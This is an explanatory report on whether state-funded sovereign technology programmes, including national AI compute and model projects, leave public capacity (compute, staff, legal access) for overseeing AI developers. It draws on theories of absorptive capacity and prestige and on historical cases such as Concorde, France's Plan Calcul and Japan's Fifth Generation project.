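# Do state-led sovereign technology programmes leave useful public capacity for AI oversight?

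## Sovereign programmes, oversight capacity and sunk costs

A sovereign technology programme is a state-led, publicly funded effort to build a technology at home so that the country depends less on foreign suppliers. Governments have run such programmes in aircraft, computing, nuclear power and satellite navigation. Many now run them in artificial intelligence (AI), where they buy specialised chips, build data centres and pay for national language models. A smaller number of governments have also begun to examine private companies' AI systems for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Both activities need computers and people who understand them, so a sovereign programme might leave a state better equipped to examine AI systems. Do the programmes leave public capacity for overseeing AI, and how much of the money cannot be recovered?

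A tentative answer is that state-led technology programmes leave some useful capacity for AI oversight, mostly in the form of skilled people, but at a far higher cost than if the state had bought that capacity directly. Hardware ages within a few years. Engineers keep their skills for longer, but they help the public only if a public body employs them. Owning computers does not give a state the right to inspect a company's model. The state needs a law or the company's consent, unless the developer has published the model's trained parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model). The answer would be wrong if programmes that ended had regularly become working inspectorates, or if states that never built a technology had regularly failed to oversee it.

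### Sovereign programmes and prestige programmes

Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, to gain independence from the United States, although the United States was an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System for years, and that after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. AI users had a similar shock in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

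Governments rarely pursue these programmes for independence alone. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts the motives for sovereign AI into three. National interest covers security and prosperity, including the protection of domestic industry and jobs. Technological sovereignty covers control over sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and the avoidance of foreign technology. Soft power covers influence abroad through technical standards and cultural leadership. CSET finds that France acts mainly for technological sovereignty, the United States and China for national interest, Singapore for soft power, and India for all three. A programme counts as sovereign if technological sovereignty is among its motives, which means somebody must have promised less dependence. CSET drew on national documents and leaders' speeches, so its classification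 covers only the motives that governments announce.

Prestige is the obvious candidate. A prestige programme is one that its sponsors value partly for the national standing it displays, apart from its direct use. Prestige is similar to soft power but narrower. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, Barnhart (2022) defines a state as having prestige when everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. States that compete for prestige therefore choose achievements that few others can match, that attract wide attention and that non-experts can understand. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, met all these conditions even though it was technically crude. Soviet engineers built it in about a month, it carried a simple radio transmitter and no scientific instruments, and its battery died after three weeks.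 President Eisenhower concluded that it posed no additional threat, but the United States went on to spend more than 4 percent of its federal budget on space and technology at the peak.

In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, Musgrave and Nexon compare the Apollo moon programme with the treasure fleets of Ming China. They argue that in both cases a leading power worried about its legitimacy put wealth and labour into a project from which it expected no appreciable military or economic return. According to the University of Toronto's summary, Lilach Gilady's book *The Price of Prestige* treats flashy space programmes and unneeded weapons as Veblen goods, which buyers want more as the price rises. In a review for the Independent Institute, Jessica Trisko Darden objects that Gilady says little about why some states spend this way and others do not.

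Sovereign programmes can also bring prestige, and Barnhart expects security and prestige motives to be mixed. The proportions probably affect what is left over. On Barnhart's account, the more a sponsor cares about standing, the more it spends on things a lay audience can see and grasp. Tests of AI systems bring less prestige than a supercomputer because they are arcane, their results are often confidential, and any fairly rich state can hire a team to run them. The 2026 forum post *Stop funding national champions, fund benchmarks* complains more rudely that sovereign computing buys "press releases, ribbon-cuttings, and job announcements" while cheaper work on evaluation is underfunded. The post is a polemic, but it fits Barnhart's theory.

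A sovereign programme is judged against its stated sovereignty goal, the independence it publicly promised, which is often vague. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts a harder version, in which every layer of the technology is domestic, with a softer one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over dependencies it accepts. CSET calls the in-between condition "partial sovereignty". The difference matters because most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. Adapting a foreign model breaks a promise of full self-sufficiency but may fulfil a promise of a fallback.

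### Oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a public body's practical ability to examine AI systems and act on what it finds. It has three parts. Evaluation compute is computing power, or paid usage of a company's model, that a public body can use to run tests. Technical staff are state employees who can design, run and interpret those tests. Audit access is the right or permission to examine a model. This can range from sending the model questions to inspecting its parameters and the developer's records.

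The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before their release. The computing comes from a national buildout, and the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) describes a first phase worth £300 million, made up of Dawn, a machine in Cambridge, and Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,444 advanced chips.

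The Institute has no legal authority to go with these resources. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. A developer can therefore end a test by declining to take part. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of this power among ten gaps in British arrangements. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October ministers proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products.

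The European Union, by contrast, began with legal authority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates a general-purpose model, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. It can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and take a model off the market. Yet Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged shortly before the enforcement powers took effect that the responsible unit was small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. Authority makes compute, staff and access more effective, because the regulator can compel developers to cooperate and to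 act on its findings. Without staff, however, the regulator cannot interpret the material it obtains.

Few sovereign programmes set out to build oversight capacity. Chatham House, the London think tank, finds six motives in national strategies: security, growth, better public services, geopolitical leverage, national values and, for the United States and China alone, dominance at the frontier. None of these is oversight of AI developers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* observes that sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependency and market concentration and seldom on large-scale dangers such as rogue AI agents. According to the forum post, India's national AI mission initially set aside about 205 million rupees for safe and trusted AI, out of roughly 104 billion, or 0.2 percent.

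There are exceptions. Stanford HAI reports that France and Brazil are building regulatory institutions in the name of AI sovereignty. But even definitions of sovereign AI tend to leave out oversight. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects with material government support, an explicit sovereign purpose and a substantial investment in infrastructure, models or data. It excludes regulatory frameworks that involve no technology investment and contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf access to commercial models, though an evaluator needs both. Sovereign programmes that strengthen oversight will therefore usually do so as a by-product.

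### What ends with a programme and what stays

Suppose a state buys a computer cluster for 100 million and spends 12 million a year running it, of which 5 million pays forty operators. After five years it ends the programme, having spent 160 million, and a dealer offers 10 million for the machines. If the state sells, the other 150 million is a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that the state cannot recover or turn to another use. Residual capacity is what the public still holds and can use once the programme's original purpose or funding has ended, and it cannot be worked out from the sunk cost. If the state sells the machines and all the operators leave for private firms, there is no residual capacity. If ten of the operators instead move to a regulator and start testing AI systems, the sunk cost is still 150 million but the residual capacity is considerable. If the state keeps the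 machines but has nobody to run them, it holds an asset it cannot use. The salaries are sunk in every case, but they may have paid for the most useful residual capacity, the operators' skills.

Sunk money should also not affect the decision about what to do next. Without the operators, the cluster costs 7 million a year to run. If the state could rent the same computing on newer chips for 4 million, it should sell the cluster, whatever it paid for it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI hardware loses value steeply as faster chips replace it. They also report that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An old cluster can therefore run better models each year than it could when new. But it still falls further behind the frontier, and frontier models are the ones states most want to examine.

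Formal models of sovereign AI tend to leave out what happens after a programme closes. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) write the capacity a state gets from spending *x* on computing as 1 − e^(−*ax*), where *a* measures how well its institutions turn money into capacity. If *a* is 0.02 per million, the first 50 million buys 63 percent of the attainable capacity and the next 50 million only another 23 percent. The formula has no time variable, so it gives a cluster the same capacity in its first year as after the programme has closed. Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, do warn that India may build "sovereign inputs" without "sovereign outcomes" unless it has lasting institutions able to audit and adapt models.

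### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a useful legacy from mere expenditure.

1. Does something usable remain? A working team, machine or body of data counts. A facility without users does not: a data centre that no laboratory draws on, writes Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, produces "little beyond electricity bills".
2. Is it in public hands? Engineers who leave for private firms may enrich the country, but a regulator cannot assign them to an inspection.
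3. Can it be turned on the technology's own developers? A state needs access to their systems and enough independence to publish or act on bad news. Independence is harder to come by when the developer is the state itself, or a national company that it pays for.
4. Would it have existed without the programme?

The hardest question is what oversight capacity would have existed without the programme. An investigator can check a laboratory's payroll and legal basis, but cannot observe the same country without the programme. Comparing countries helps only partly, because states that launch large programmes tend to have strong universities, engineers and money already, and might have produced good overseers anyway. AISI, for example, uses computers from a public buildout, but its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Without the buildout,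 it might have rented computing and continued.

A programme should also be compared both with no programme and with the same money spent differently, because it can pass the first comparison and fail the second badly. In an article on sovereign budgets, Christoph asks finance ministries to make the second comparison before they approve any AI spending. Funding oversight directly looks cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski put independent testing, with the skills to support it, at tens of millions of dollars a year, and the forum post proposes a national benchmark institute at 100 million dollars over five years. Both figures are rough. However, Christoph concedes that a strict test would have rejected some investments that later paid off, since people find uses that nobody forecast. Christoph therefore proposes treating such spending as an option with a price and an expiry date, through small staged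 commitments that a ministry must renew or close.

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each with different weaknesses. Theory can explain why building a technology might teach a state to judge it, or might make the state its advocate, but it cannot show how often either happens. Case histories follow people and machines after a programme ends, though historians favour famous programmes and each history covers a single course of events. Statistical studies come closest to the missing comparison because they compare many places or firms, but they mostly count patents, firms and jobs, which are only distantly related to the ability to inspect a model. Official audits establish what the money bought and whether anyone used it, often before a programme is over and its lasting effects can be measured. Inventories of projects cover the present wave of sovereign AI broadly and record promises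 more reliably than results. The working practice of today's evaluators is the most direct evidence of whether compute, staff or access runs short first, but it goes back only about three years.

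## Theory of why building a technology may or may not equip a state to oversee it

The argument that building a technology teaches a state to judge it comes mainly from research on companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognise what is valuable in other people's work, take it in and apply it commercially. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A firm's research therefore yields findings and also keeps its staff able to follow what competitors and universities are doing. Manufacturing experience has a similar effect, and firms can also build this ability more directly by sending staff for advanced training.

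By the same reasoning, officials who have never trained or tested a model would struggle to tell a rigorous test from a weak one in a developer's safety report. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is complex and not tailored to the firm's needs. AI developers' internal records fit that description, since they are not written for regulators.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory only indirectly, by asking whether firms' research spending responds to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn. This measures firms' incentive to learn, not the quality of their judgement. The theory also concerns commercial uses of knowledge, whereas an inspector looks for faults that a developer may prefer to hide.

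### From building to inspecting

A sovereign programme must meet several conditions to improve oversight. First, the work must be deep enough to teach people something. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned the programming language LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also cite evidence that people who stop practising a type of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next. An engineer who prepares the data for a national language model, runs the training and works out why it failed gets the necessary practice, while a civil servant who manages the contract gets only brief exposure.

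Those engineers must then work for the public, and whether they do depends on how the state builds the technology. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) distinguish four approaches. Under outsourced provision, the government buys or borrows from companies, as India does with more than 18,000 chips that its suppliers still own. Under networked collaboration, it funds universities and research institutes, as Canada does. Under what they call state-corporate fusion, the governments of China and the United Arab Emirates steer companies through ownership and investment. Under a public option, such as Japan's ABCI computing system, the government pays for the technology and runs it.

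Sitaraman and Parek argue that networks and public options build public expertise, which also improves the state's capacity to regulate. They say outsourcing leaves the state knowing less about AI and so less able to buy, regulate or use it. This is plausible, but they mention the link to regulation in only one clause, in a list of benefits, and give no example of a regulator that improved this way. Networked programmes also leave much of the skill in universities rather than with the regulator.

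Staff must also keep their knowledge current. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can face "lockout", in which it no longer notices the signals that would lead it to invest again, and catching up becomes more expensive. A sovereign programme with a fixed end date runs the same risk. Its engineers may be excellent judges of the technology when the programme closes but lose that ability within a few years unless somebody pays them to keep working on it.

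Finally, inspectors need colleagues who can understand them. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", specialists who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, and warn that a few gatekeepers are not enough if the rest of the organisation lacks the background. A ministry staffed by lawyers would have this problem even if it hired one brilliant engineer.

A state may not need to have built a technology itself to be able to oversee it. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy absorptive capacity, because new technical staff take a long time to learn its products, routines and contacts. But their doubt concerns knowledge that a firm has to integrate with its other activities, and testing another organisation's model requires less integration. AISI recruited some of its leaders from AI companies, and so acquired knowledge that privately funded research had already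 produced.

Absorptive capacity is specific to a field. Training a modest national model may teach a team a lot about data and training runs but little about whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Research on how to test AI systems builds skill in the area where an overseer needs it. The theory therefore supports keeping technical work inside public bodies, but it gives weaker support to building a whole national technology as a way to gain oversight skills.

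### Why sponsors may neglect oversight

In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady argues that a high price is part of what attracts states to prestige projects. By that logic, oversight is less attractive because it is cheap. Gilady's example of United Nations peacekeeping, recounted in the Independent Institute's review of the book, shows the pattern. In 1990 the three largest contributors of personnel were Canada, Finland and Austria, and by 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda. Gilady attributes the change to participation becoming too cheap to set the middle powers apart. If AI safety institutes follow the same pattern, governments will lose interest in them as more countries open one, whether or not there is still work to do.

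Voters can push governments the same way even if they don't care about prestige. *Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) uses a formal model to show how. In the model, a government provides two public goods, and the result of each depends on the government's ability, its effort and chance. Voters see only the results and use them to guess the government's ability. Chance has less influence on the more visible good, so voters learn more about ability from it.

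Suppose voters' initial uncertainty about the government's ability has a variance of 1, and chance adds a variance of 1 to the visible good and 4 to the less visible one. An extra unit of the visible good raises voters' estimate of that ability by 0.44, compared with 0.11 for the less visible good. Effort on the visible good therefore improves the government's reputation four times as much as the same effort on the other, even if voters value both goods equally.

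Mani and Mukand developed their model of governments' bias towards visible goods with famine relief and malnutrition in mind, but it fits AI spending well. Journalists can photograph a computing centre and report its number of chips, whereas the result of good oversight is harm that does not occur, which a careful developer might have prevented anyway. In the model, the bias grows with democracy up to an intermediate level and then shrinks, and provision of less visible goods can settle at either a low or a high level depending on what voters expect. A public that expected competent inspection of AI might therefore get it. Nobody has tested the model on technology programmes, so this remains an analogy.

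A state that sponsors a model also has reasons to go easy on it. The officials who approved an unsafe national model would have to report that they had funded it, and the engineers best able to test it may have helped to build it. Tran (2026) argues in *Who Can Change Course?* that neither the provider nor the sponsor should be the only judge of whether scrutiny is worthwhile. Tran notes that when a decision-maker never hears the adverse evidence, a system can appear to succeed because nobody has recorded its failures. Governments that both promoted and regulated nuclear power faced the same conflict of interest.

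The conflict of interest matters less for AI than it first seems, because most governments that worry about frontier models are worried about foreign ones. A state with a national champion might even test foreign competitors too harshly. An outsider could check for this bias by comparing how severely the state tests domestic and foreign models.

Another objection is that specialised assets are hard to reuse. This applies strongly to factory tooling made for a single product and less to AI chips, which can test models as well as train them. People fall somewhere in between. Cohen and Levinthal point out that much of what research staff know concerns their own organisation's routines, and that a group whose members all share a specialised language may resist outside ideas. A team that has spent ten years on one national model could bring its habits and some of its loyalties to a regulator.

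Even assets that could be reused may go unused. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, that sovereign AI can become a vehicle for "duplicative or stranded public investment". They argue that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to models and applications, because single firms or countries dominate several layers and large producers have lower costs. A government that tries may end up with something more expensive and worse than it could have bought. They recommend choosing a few layers where a government can improve its position within three to five years, and managing its dependence on foreign suppliers in the others.

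Tanner and colleagues do not estimate how much investment is stranded. The report discloses that Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell the services that sovereign programmes would replace. The warning that investment could be stranded is still reasonable, but they do not show how often this happens.

A programme could even reduce oversight. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, argues that sovereign projects draw talent, computing and research money away from public-interest work, and that national security priorities move research into closed laboratories. Skilled people are scarce, so engineers hired by a national laboratory are unavailable to regulators. Frazier is mainly concerned with health, climate and education, but AI testing would face the same competition.

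### Compute, staff and access as complements

Even a programme that leaves useful assets may leave the wrong ones. An evaluator needs computing, people and permission at the same time, and a simple model captures this:

yearly evaluations = min(compute available / compute per evaluation, staff / staff per evaluation, models accessible)

Here "min" means the smallest of the three numbers, and an evaluation is one full examination of one model. Economists call such inputs complements because more of one is useful only alongside the others.

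Suppose a public evaluator has 2,000 units of computing and each evaluation uses 100, so it has enough computing for 20 evaluations. Each evaluation also occupies three staff for a year, so its 24 staff can complete 8 in that time. Developers have given it access to only 3 models, so it can complete only 3 evaluations. If a sovereign programme doubled its computing, it could still complete only 3. Access to ten models would raise the number to 8, and the evaluator would then need more staff to go further.

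If the model is right, a government should find out which input is scarcest before spending anything. Most sovereign programmes mainly buy computing, so they help an evaluator only if it is short of computing.

The model is deliberately strict, and two developments could loosen it. One is the spread of open-weight models. The access limit almost disappears for these models, so the evaluator in the example could complete 8 evaluations instead of 3. But it would have to run the models on its own machines. If that tripled the compute per evaluation, it would have enough for only 6 full evaluations, and doubling its compute would raise the total to 8. Public computing is therefore most useful for overseeing open-weight models. Tanner and colleagues recommend that countries without the resources for frontier models work with open-weight ones and build independent evaluation capacity, but this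 would leave the access limit in place for every closed model.

AI agents that write and run tests could loosen the staff limit. If they halved the staff needed per evaluation but used 50% more compute, the evaluator would have staff for 16 evaluations and compute for 13. It could complete 13 if every model were open, but still only three if developers continued to grant access to three models. People would also have to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. An evaluator that relied on a developer's own agents to test that developer's models would lose some independence.

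Fixed proportions are too rigid, because clever staff can design tests that need less computing, and extra computing can replace some staff time through automated searches for failures. One way to allow for this is to take the square root of the product of computing and staff capacity. With enough computing for 20 evaluations and enough staff for 8, that gives about 12.6 evaluations, and doubling the computing raises it to about 17.9. Extra computing therefore has some value when access is plentiful. With access to only three models, however, the total is still 3, because neither computing nor talent can substitute for permission to examine a closed model.

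### Tran's conversion problem

An evaluation achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. Tran reviews 72 references on sovereignty, learning and governance, and asks how institutions turn resources into the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Tran calls the gap between having resources and using them the conversion problem. A regulator with strong legal powers but too few qualified staff has this problem, and so does a ministry whose domestically hosted model depends on a foreign supplier's updates.

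Tran proposes five conditions for closing the gap:

1. Institutions recognise relevant knowledge and retain it.
2. They pass it on to other institutions that need it.
3. People can challenge a decision safely, and the challenge can make a difference.
4. Somebody has the authority to order a correction.
5. A workable alternative remains, so that the correction is possible.

A pair of imaginary hospitals illustrates the last two. In one, a committee can order staff to stop using an AI system, but the hospital cannot safely manage without it. The other could easily change supplier, but nobody there has a duty to consider complaints. Neither hospital can correct a mistake, and more computing would not help.

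Tran also gives a formula for how capability changes over time, which the models of sovereign AI in the previous section lacked. The yearly change is χ*I* − *D*, where *I* is the inflow of opportunities to learn, χ is the share that institutions convert into lasting capability, and *D* is the yearly loss through departures and obsolescence. Suppose a programme gives 20 engineers a year deep experience, public bodies retain a quarter of them, and 3 leave each year. Public bodies then gain 2 engineers a year and have 20 after a decade. If the programme closes and 3 engineers continue to leave each year, the team is gone in less than seven years. Doubling the programme would raise the yearly gain to 7. Retaining half of the engineers would have the same effect and would probably be much cheaper.

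The numbers in this example are invented, and Tran assigns none to any country because the data do not exist. Tran compares the United States, China, and France within the European Union, and finds that sources document resources and formal institutions well but barely document corrections. Sources on the United States record investment, research and models, but do not establish whether public bodies retain expertise after a project ends. Sources on China describe mandates to coordinate, but include few records of what happened to particular complaints. France had 30 percent more researchers per head in 2023 than in 2013, but that figure does not show whether a hospital or ministry keeps its experts when a contract ends. Tran could not follow comparable challenges from the first complaint through an official response to a completed correction in any of the three cases.

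Tran chose the 72 references for their relevance and did not keep a complete record of the search, so nobody can check what the selection left out. Half of them are conceptual or theoretical works, and only 24 supply evidence about the cases. The selection favours English-language sources, which seriously weakens the evidence on China. The three cases leave out the United Kingdom, which has one of the best-known public evaluators. Nobody has tested whether all five conditions are necessary. Tran acknowledges that missing records do not prove that corrections never happened. The review is better evidence of what researchers have measured than of how well states correct themselves.

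### What each theory predicts

These theories differ most in what they predict will happen when a programme ends. If building a technology gives people a lasting ability to judge it, former builders should be working in public bodies and still be good at assessing it years later. If sponsors mostly want display, the machines and ceremonies should come first, and inspectors should be appointed late or after an accident. Both could be true of the same programme at different stages, so dates and staff lists are better evidence than official descriptions. The table lists the evidence that would support or count against each argument.

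| Argument | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorptive capacity (Cohen and Levinthal) | Public evaluators employ people who built the technology, and skills fade where funding stops | States that never built the technology inspect it equally well |
| Public provision (Sitaraman and Parek) | Programmes that the state runs leave more public expertise than outsourced ones | Outsourced programmes leave just as much |
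| Prestige and visibility (Gilady; Mani and Mukand) | Testing gets a small share of the budget and gets it late | Prestige programmes fund strong inspectorates from the start |
| Sponsor's reluctance | States are gentler with national projects than with foreign ones | Sponsors publish damaging findings about their own projects |
| Stranded investment (Tanner and colleagues) | Auditors find idle or duplicate facilities | Facilities stay busy and cost no more than rented ones |
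| Complements | Evaluators with ample computing still lack staff or access | Extra computing alone produces more evaluations of closed models |
| Conversion problem (Tran) | Expertise and equipment grow without more corrections | Records show findings leading regularly to corrections |

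## Case histories of Concorde, the Plan Calcul, the Fifth Generation project and Alvey

Concorde, France's Plan Calcul, Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey Programme all finished long enough ago to show what remained after their funding ended, though none of their sponsors set out to train inspectors.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together. In *When Missions Fail*, Kelsey (2023) traces the British side through government files and places Concorde among the projects that Conservative governments of the 1950s hoped would help Britain overtake the United States and win export markets. Officials also feared losing the ability to design large aircraft. R. R. Duddy, an engineer who helped run the project in government, warned in 1970 that cancellation would reduce the design site at Filton, near Bristol, to a subcontractor for the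 Americans. Prestige mattered too. In 1974 the minister Tony Benn told the Cabinet that Britain made nothing else so far ahead of its rivals.

Few officials expected Concorde to make money. In 1962 the Treasury thought costs were certain to rise and doubted that the aircraft could compete with slower jets. Ministers carried on mainly because they feared for the aircraft industry. Later they also feared for relations with France while Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community. By the early 1970s more than 24,000 people in Britain were working on the project. Officials calculated in 1970 that stopping it would still save about £150 million, or about £2 billion in 2023 prices.

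The best-known estimate of the cost is in David Henderson's 1977 article "Two British Errors". Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, used cost-benefit analysis, which compares the value of what a project produces with the value of the resources it uses. He estimated that Concorde and a British type of nuclear reactor had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. That was 12 to 13 times what all British universities were then spending on research and development. Kelsey reports the two losses as a single sum, so the figure is not the loss on Concorde alone.

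Concorde failed almost completely to meet its export goal. In the mid-1960s planners assumed that 150 would be built, and the factories in Bristol and Toulouse prepared to build three a month. By the end of 1973 the manufacturers expected to sell only about forty. They asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter version with a longer range, which they said would sell at least 130. Officials from several departments did not believe them and recommended stopping at fourteen. Only the state airlines of Britain and France took the aircraft, under pressure and for less than it cost to make.

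Concorde may also have kept Britain from taking a better route to the same goal. In December 1970 the Cabinet dropped the BAC 3-11, a British subsonic wide-body jet, partly because it could not afford both that and Concorde. Britain did keep a place in the industry, but by working with foreign partners on subsonic aircraft. British Aerospace later joined Airbus, and Rolls-Royce supplied engines for American aircraft.

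Most of the skills developed for Concorde stayed in companies, and they may have been less special than its supporters hoped. A 1971 study surveyed the firms that built or supplied the aircraft and found that the work was straightforward for most of them. It concluded that the evidence for spin-off benefits was too weak to justify large projects.

The state also had its own aeronautical engineers. Duddy and James Hamilton, the project's director-general, had both spent long careers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory. They kept supporting Concorde after other senior officials at the Ministry of Technology, mostly economists and general administrators, wanted to cancel it. The theory of absorptive capacity would make the two engineers ideal overseers, because they understood the aircraft better than anyone else in government. They were right about the engineering,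 since the aircraft flew well, but the dispute was about whether Britain should be building it at all, and their expertise gave them a stake in that decision.

Officials' doubts about Concorde did not always reach the Cabinet. In 1970 officials told Geoffrey Rippon, the Minister of Technology, that the project was not economic, but he told the Cabinet in a paper that it was too early to judge. The president of the Board of Trade likewise ignored officials who wanted him to argue for cancellation. Ministers kept what Whitehall knew from the Cabinet, which is a simple form of Tran's conversion problem.

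Edward Heath, the prime minister, complained that no part of government could weigh such a question as a whole, and in 1971 he set up the Central Policy Review Staff to do so. Its first head, Lord Rothschild, had directed research at Shell. His paper on Concorde opened, "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." He still advised continuing the programme, for political reasons. In 1973 the unit helped to cut back the programme, and Kelsey credits it with much of Whitehall's new realism about national technology. Concorde therefore left Britain with some capacity to scrutinise technology programmes, but this arose in reaction to the failure and came mostly from people who had not built the aircraft. The government abolished the unit in 1983.

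The number of engineers and scientists in the British government also fell, with scientific civil servants declining from about 18,000 in the late 1960s to 7,300 in 1997. Those totals cover every department, so Concorde's end can explain only a small part of the decline. But the decline suggests that skills acquired in a large programme will not stay in public hands if the state is cutting its technical staff at the same time.

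Aircraft certification was the part of Concorde that came closest to oversight. No existing airworthiness code suited a supersonic airliner, so the British and French authorities wrote joint standards and certified the aircraft against them. In 1970 European authorities began to write common codes for ordinary large aircraft, mainly because European companies were starting to build ordinary airliners together, above all through Airbus. The European Union's aviation safety agency maintains the descendants of those codes today. Concorde probably gave staff at the British and French authorities useful practice in working together, but both authorities existed before the project.

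### The Plan Calcul

In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul to build a French computer industry that could supply the state without American permission. It did so because General Electric, an American company, had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, and the US government had held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons work.

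The French government combined several small computer makers into a national champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and supported it for about nine years with research subsidies, loans and orders from public bodies. Adding up the subsidies would understate the policy's cost, because a ministry that has to buy a slower or more expensive French machine also bears part of that cost.

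CII did not end the dependence that had led to its creation. It built its first large computer, an American design, under licence from Scientific Data Systems of California, much as many national AI projects now adapt foreign models. The company later designed its own machines, and in 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in Unidata, a European alliance. Two years later a new French government merged CII with Honeywell Bull, in which the American company Honeywell held the majority, and Unidata collapsed. French shareholders held a narrow majority of the merged firm, but it relied on Honeywell for much of its technology.

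The plan also created a public research institute, the Institut de recherche en informatique et en automatique (IRIA), which opened in 1967 at Rocquencourt, near Versailles. In the 1970s a team there under Louis Pouzin built Cyclades, an experimental network in which the computers at either end made sure that data arrived, so the network could be simple. The designers of the internet's protocols adopted the idea. France stopped funding Cyclades by the end of the decade but kept the institute. In 1979, four years after giving up on an independent CII, the government reorganised IRIA as a national institute, now called Inria.

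Inria now belongs to INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security that the French government set up in 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies. The other members are the cybersecurity agency, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Concorde, the Fifth Generation project and Alvey have no such direct link to present-day AI oversight.

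The 1966 Plan Calcul deserves only part of the credit for Inria's role in AI oversight. Inria began working on AI oversight after 58 years, and the state funded its research throughout, which kept its skills current. France also had university computing laboratories before the plan began, including one in Grenoble, so it would probably have had some public computer scientists without it. The plan added an institute with its own budget and staff that the government could still use after it lost interest in national computers.

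### The Fifth Generation project

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, when it had nearly caught up with the United States in computer hardware. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) describes earlier schemes run by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) as ways to transfer existing technology to Japanese firms so that they could compete with IBM. The new project instead aimed to put Japan in the lead, with computers that were supposed to understand speech, reason and explain their conclusions. MITI expected them to be the computers of the 1990s.

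Work on the Fifth Generation project began in 1982 at a purpose-built laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Its researchers chose to combine parallel computing with logic programming. Most computers at the time carried out one instruction after another, whereas a parallel computer divides a task among many processors that work at once. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for what follows from them. Given the rule that parents are older than their children and the fact that Aiko is Ken's mother, the computer can derive that Aiko is older than Ken. ICOT's planners expected the two techniques to suit each other because large problems involve many possible chains of reasoning, which separate processors can follow at the same time.

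The government spent about 54 billion yen over the project's planned ten years. MITI had wanted the eight participating companies to match its money, but they only lent researchers, and the government covered that cost too. The project then ran for an extra year to try to build its target machine with 1,000 processors. MITI then granted one more year for researchers to rewrite the software to run on conventional computers.

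The hardware fell short, and the three largest machines at ICOT's 1992 conference had only 256 processors each. Ray reports that the project met its targets for the first phase, up to 1984, and later produced some notable technical results, but that the companies gradually lost interest. According to Michael Cusumano, whom Ray cites, only the firm that had agreed to make the hardware showed any enthusiasm. NEC left its logo off the equipment it displayed in 1992. It sold one product from its work with ICOT, a system for managing airline crews, but this used conventional technology.

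The Fifth Generation project failed commercially partly because it could not change direction. By the mid-1980s other approaches looked more promising, among them neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. But MITI had promised the Ministry of Finance a machine with 1,000 processors and felt bound to build one. Companies had little influence on the plan and no money of their own at stake. In contrast, the computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens set up a laboratory in Munich in 1984 without government funds. It changed its emphasis as circumstances changed and tied its smaller projects to what its owners could sell.

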